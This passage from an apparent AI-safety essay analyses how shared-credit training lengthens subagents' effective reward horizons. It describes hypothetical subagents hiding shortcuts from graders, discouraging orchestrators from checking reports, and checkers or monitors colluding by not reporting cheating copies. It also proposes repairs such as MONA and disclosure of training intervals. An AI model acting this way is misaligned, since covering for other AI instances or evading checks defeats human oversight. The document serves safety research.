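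Shah and the commenter base their arguments on the period that the reward covers, and Drexler bases his on the limits of the task. None of them claims that a short run is enough to keep an agent myopic. Readers can easily think they do, because when an agent works alone and is graded on finishing, its run, its task and its reward period all end together. A subagent trained on the orchestrator's final reward finishes its run before its reward period ends.

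### Ten minutes' work in a week-long task

A single worker instance usually runs briefly. If Kimi K2.6 spreads its 4,000 steps over 300 subagents, each one averages about thirteen steps. But when the worker and orchestrator share weights, the network that takes four turns to look for a founding date may also run for days as an orchestrator. The weights that determine the worker's goals are then also used in much longer runs.

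The premise about training is far from true on long tasks. If a subagent works for ten minutes and the grader marks the orchestrator's finished project a week later, the subagent's training horizon under shared credit is about a thousand times as long as its run. Shah's argument still applies, because his limit was a week or a month of training, regardless of how many instances share the work.

The weaker argument that remains is that training responds to nothing after the final grade and goals don't reach much further than training, so the subagent doesn't care what happens after the grade. This is some reason to doubt that the subagent cares about next year, but no reason to think it is indifferent to the rest of the week. During that week, it might gain by discouraging the orchestrator from checking its report, or by hiding a shortcut until the grader has finished.

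Shared credit changes Drexler's argument in the same way. He suggests that developers can train out wasteful planning along with wasteful actions. If the subtask reward ignores the orchestrator, thinking about what the orchestrator will do next wastes effort. Under shared credit, that thinking can raise the final reward, so training no longer discourages it. Planning for events after the grade is still wasteful.

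A narrow task doesn't guarantee narrow methods. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky's remark that an agent could pursue even a goal like playing the best possible game of chess by turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery. Limits on time and resources make such a plan unattractive, but when a subagent is trained on the orchestrator's final reward, the relevant time limit is the orchestrator's.

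The weaker argument also depends on rollouts staying short. Another commenter on Byrnes's essay expects T to grow to a year, ten years or more, because many of the most valuable tasks need long-term memory and don't divide easily into small pieces. Short subagent runs wouldn't prevent this, since a year-long project could consist entirely of ten-minute jobs.

The difficulty of collecting grades might keep T short. In the example of the two founding-date reports, it took about 400 rollouts to detect a ten-point difference in success. If each rollout lasted a year, a developer would have to run 400 projects at once or wait several years for the grades. A developer could avoid the wait by having a judge reward progress that it expects to lead to good results later. This would keep T short, but the judge would be rewarding the subagent for serving long-term results.

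### A thirty-year career plan

The premise that goals reach little further than training was already doubtful, because a goal like wanting the user to have the right date has no time limit. Byrnes rejects the premise for the kind of AI that concerns him most, a future "brain-like" system that learns a model of the world and plans with it. He tells the commenter that "There isn't really any T" linking how far ahead such a system plans to how long its training rewards took to arrive. His example is his ten-year-old son, who has a thirty-year career plan.

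The example shows that an agent can adopt a goal more distant than any reward it has received, but not how often this happens in a language model trained on tasks that last a few minutes. Byrnes says he wasn't making equally strong claims about reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks, which is closer to what MATPO and WideSeek-R1 do. He claims only that training setups like MONA, which are meant to produce just short-term desires, may accidentally produce long-term ones as well.

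Shah told 80,000 Hours that a model which learns to deceive on short tasks might go on to deceive on long ones. He knows of no argument that rules this out, but he doesn't think people should predict it by default. I think a short training horizon is some evidence of a short goal horizon, but that evidence is too weak to rely on as the only safeguard for a system that could do serious harm.

### What a short run still prevents

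A short run limits what a worker can do, whatever its goals. The founding-date subagent has four turns, starts without the orchestrator's conversation, and can influence the rest of the task only through its report. To affect a newspaper's correction two years later, it would have to rely on a few sentences about a founding date.

Mallen of Redwood Research considers an even narrower case, a model that cares only about the return on its current action, and thinks such a model would find it nearly impossible to take over with one action. A subagent that ends after four turns also has less opportunity to reflect on its goals and change them than an orchestrator that runs for days. Mallen expects that when a model with mostly short-term goals reflects on what it wants, any small long-term goals it has are somewhat likely to become dominant, because a model pursuing a goal like maximising the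 current reward does little to preserve that goal.

These limits depend on the subagent's tools and on how the developer runs it. A MATPO worker can only search the web and read pages. A coding subagent that can edit files may leave something for later instances to find, which gives it a channel besides its report. Resuming a stopped subagent, or starting one with a copy of the orchestrator's conversation, also removes some of the limits.

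The limits also apply to each instance separately. Suppose a network has learned to favour one business directory over company histories, and it runs as a subagent 10,000 times a day. Each report has a small effect, but the effects all go in the same direction, even if the copies never communicate or plan anything. A developer who checks reports one at a time could miss a pattern that would be obvious across a thousand of them.

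A system with short-sighted workers can still pursue long-term goals. Drexler accepts that the organisations or AI agents that employ bounded services might well pursue power and resources themselves. An orchestrator with a long-term goal could use workers that care only about their own reports, just as a person with a long-term goal can use a calculator.

### A common interest in the grade

When several AI systems do different parts of a job, one safeguard is to give some of them a reason to catch the others' mistakes. Drexler lists conditions that make collusion easier, including few participants, similar histories and objectives, and repeated decisions that everyone can observe. He also lists conditions that disrupt it, such as opposing objectives, one-off decisions that the others can't see, and ignorance of the wider situation.

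By these criteria, WideSeek-R1's subagents are poorly placed to collude. Each one runs once, can't see what the others are doing and may know only its own subtask. However, they share weights, which makes them very similar, and shared credit gives them a common objective, because every instance in the rollout gains when the grade goes up.

That is useful when the grade is right. For example, the inspector that Wang and colleagues trained mostly on shared credit learned to make fewer mistakes. Problems arise when the grade is wrong.

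Suppose the training questions ask when companies were founded, and the answer key comes from a business directory that is sometimes wrong. One subagent finds the year, and another checks it. A checker with its own reward for spotting years that the evidence doesn't support should object when the first subagent repeats the directory's mistake. Under shared credit, that objection can lower both subagents' reward by replacing an answer the grader would have marked right with one it marks wrong. Over many such questions, training pushes the first subagent to trust the directory and the checker not to object. This can happen even if neither subagent knows about the other's training or sends it a message.

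The same problem could affect monitors that look for misbehavior. Mallen expects a reward-seeking monitor to report a copy of itself that is cheating, because covering for the copy would risk the monitor's own reward and gain it nothing. This assumes that the monitor's reward is separate from the copy's. If both were part of the same rollout and trained on the same final reward, reporting a cheat that the grader would have missed could lower the monitor's reward.

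Mallen also describes two obstacles to collusion between actions that each seek only their own return. Actions that gained control of the reward system would have no selfish reason to reward the earlier actions that had helped them. And each action might leave the risky work to others, since helping would risk getting caught and it might share in the reward without helping. Mallen doesn't find these obstacles very reassuring, partly because rewarding the helpers would take almost no resources.

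Shared credit weakens both obstacles within a rollout. The training program gives every instance the same advantage, so a subagent that helps win an undeserved grade automatically gets credit for it. It also shares any penalty, so it can't protect its own reward by leaving the risk to others. Because credit is shared only within a rollout, it wouldn't give subagents in different rollouts any reason to work together.

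### Repairs and their cost

A developer who wants subagents to have short training horizons can reward each report without waiting for the final answer. For instance, a grader could check whether each date in the report has a supporting source. Training would then stop favoring reports that leave out doubts to suit the orchestrator. In the earlier example, this would have lowered the system's success rate from 60% to 50%, because the orchestrator handled those doubts badly. Such a drop isn't inevitable. Zeng and colleagues compared the two approaches on problems where the same answer key could grade both the workers' answers and the final answer, and workers trained alone on their own answers did better than workers trained on the final reward.

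MONA replaces the later reward with an overseer's forecast, so a report can be rewarded for helping the orchestrator in ways the overseer understands. Farquhar and colleagues allow this forecast to come from human ratings, a learned reward model, a prediction market or a research project. MONA's ban on using observed outcomes rules out several existing methods for automatically scoring individual steps.

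Farquhar and colleagues write that a MONA agent will get less reward than one trained in the ordinary way "almost by definition". As an example of what it might miss, they give Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first took the move for a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. A subagent trained with MONA could likewise miss an unusual search strategy that works for reasons its overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because they think the risks are limited and developers should improve their monitoring first. Byrnes rules MONA out mainly because he expects it to limit capabilities too much.

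A developer could also choose an intermediate horizon. In the Camera Dropbox gridworld, Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the overseer's forecasts. The larger the errors, the further ahead training had to count real rewards before the agent did the task well. But even with large errors, they found horizons at which the agent did well without blocking the camera. With an intermediate horizon, the founding-date subagent might be rewarded for whether the orchestrator could use its report on the next turn, but not for whether the final answer was right. No one knows whether a safe middle range exists in real multi-agent systems, and any such range would probably vary from task to task.

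Drexler suggests a different repair for AI systems that give advice. If training rewards advice for its results, the adviser gains by persuading people to take it. He proposes optimising for the results that would follow if the client accepted the advice, so that persuasion earns nothing. Suppose the founding-date subagent can write a confident report or a candid one, and the orchestrator falls back on a guess when it rejects a report:

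| Report | Orchestrator uses it | Success when used | Success when rejected | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 90% | 60% | 40% | 58% |
| Candid | 50% | 70% | 40% | 55% |

Shared credit favors the confident report, because the orchestrator uses it more often. Drexler's method favors the candid one, which leads to more right answers when used. The comparison is fair only if the orchestrator doesn't save candid reports for easy questions, so the developer might have to make it use every report during training. This fix removes the incentive to get reports accepted, but it doesn't shorten the subagent's horizon, because the reward still depends on the final answer.

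### Rewards that only look short-term

Calling something a subtask reward says little about how far ahead it reaches. A developer could use the name for any of these:

| How the program computes the "subtask reward" | Latest event that can change the subagent's update |
|---|---|
| A grader checks whether each date has a source | The grader's check |
| A judge predicts whether the final answer will be right | The judge's prediction |
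| A frozen orchestrator finishes the task several times using the report, and the program averages the grades | The last of those grades |
| The program waits for the real answer and scores the report by how much it helped | The final grade |

Scoring a report by letting a frozen orchestrator finish the task doesn't evaluate the report on its own, because the score depends on what the orchestrator does with it. In MONA, a summary writer whose score depended on a frozen reader in this way learned to steer that reader. A judge that predicts accurately, like Carlsmith's overseer, can have nearly the same effect as the final grade.

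### What a developer would have to disclose

To check whether the argument applies to a particular system, an outsider would need to know which rewards the developer trained each role on and what span of time those rewards covered. Knowing that subagents run for ten minutes, or that they get subtask rewards, isn't enough.

An adequate statement for the founding-date system could consist of four facts: one network plays both roles, the developer trained it on both roles' text using the final grade, the grade arrived at most three hours after a subagent ended, and no reward carried over between tasks. A reader could then see that the argument from short runs fails, while Shah's argument applies with a limit of just over three hours.

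Other systems would need more detail. If the developer froze the subagents, the statement should describe the training that produced their weights. If a judge scored the reports, the statement should specify whether the judge saw later results or learned from earlier final grades. It should also specify which instances shared a reward, especially if some were supposed to check the others, and whether the developer chose between model versions by their results over longer periods.

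The longest interval matters more here than the average. If most rollouts end within an hour but a few last a month, some updates depend on consequences a month away. The developer should report the interval in calendar time as well as in turns, because twenty turns could take two minutes, or two weeks if the orchestrator has to wait for people to reply.

Developers publish little of this, as Zhang found for the agents in Claude Code and Codex. Shah is wary of firm promises by companies to release information, since some of it could help people build weapons or reveal research methods that a company has reasons to protect. He prefers giving outside evaluators enough access to study a company's practices closely and publish a report, probably with redactions. A company might want to protect how it divides credit among its agents, but disclosing the length of the interval would reveal much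 less. An evaluator could confirm that length from the training logs by comparing when each subagent ended with when the last event that its update depended on occurred.
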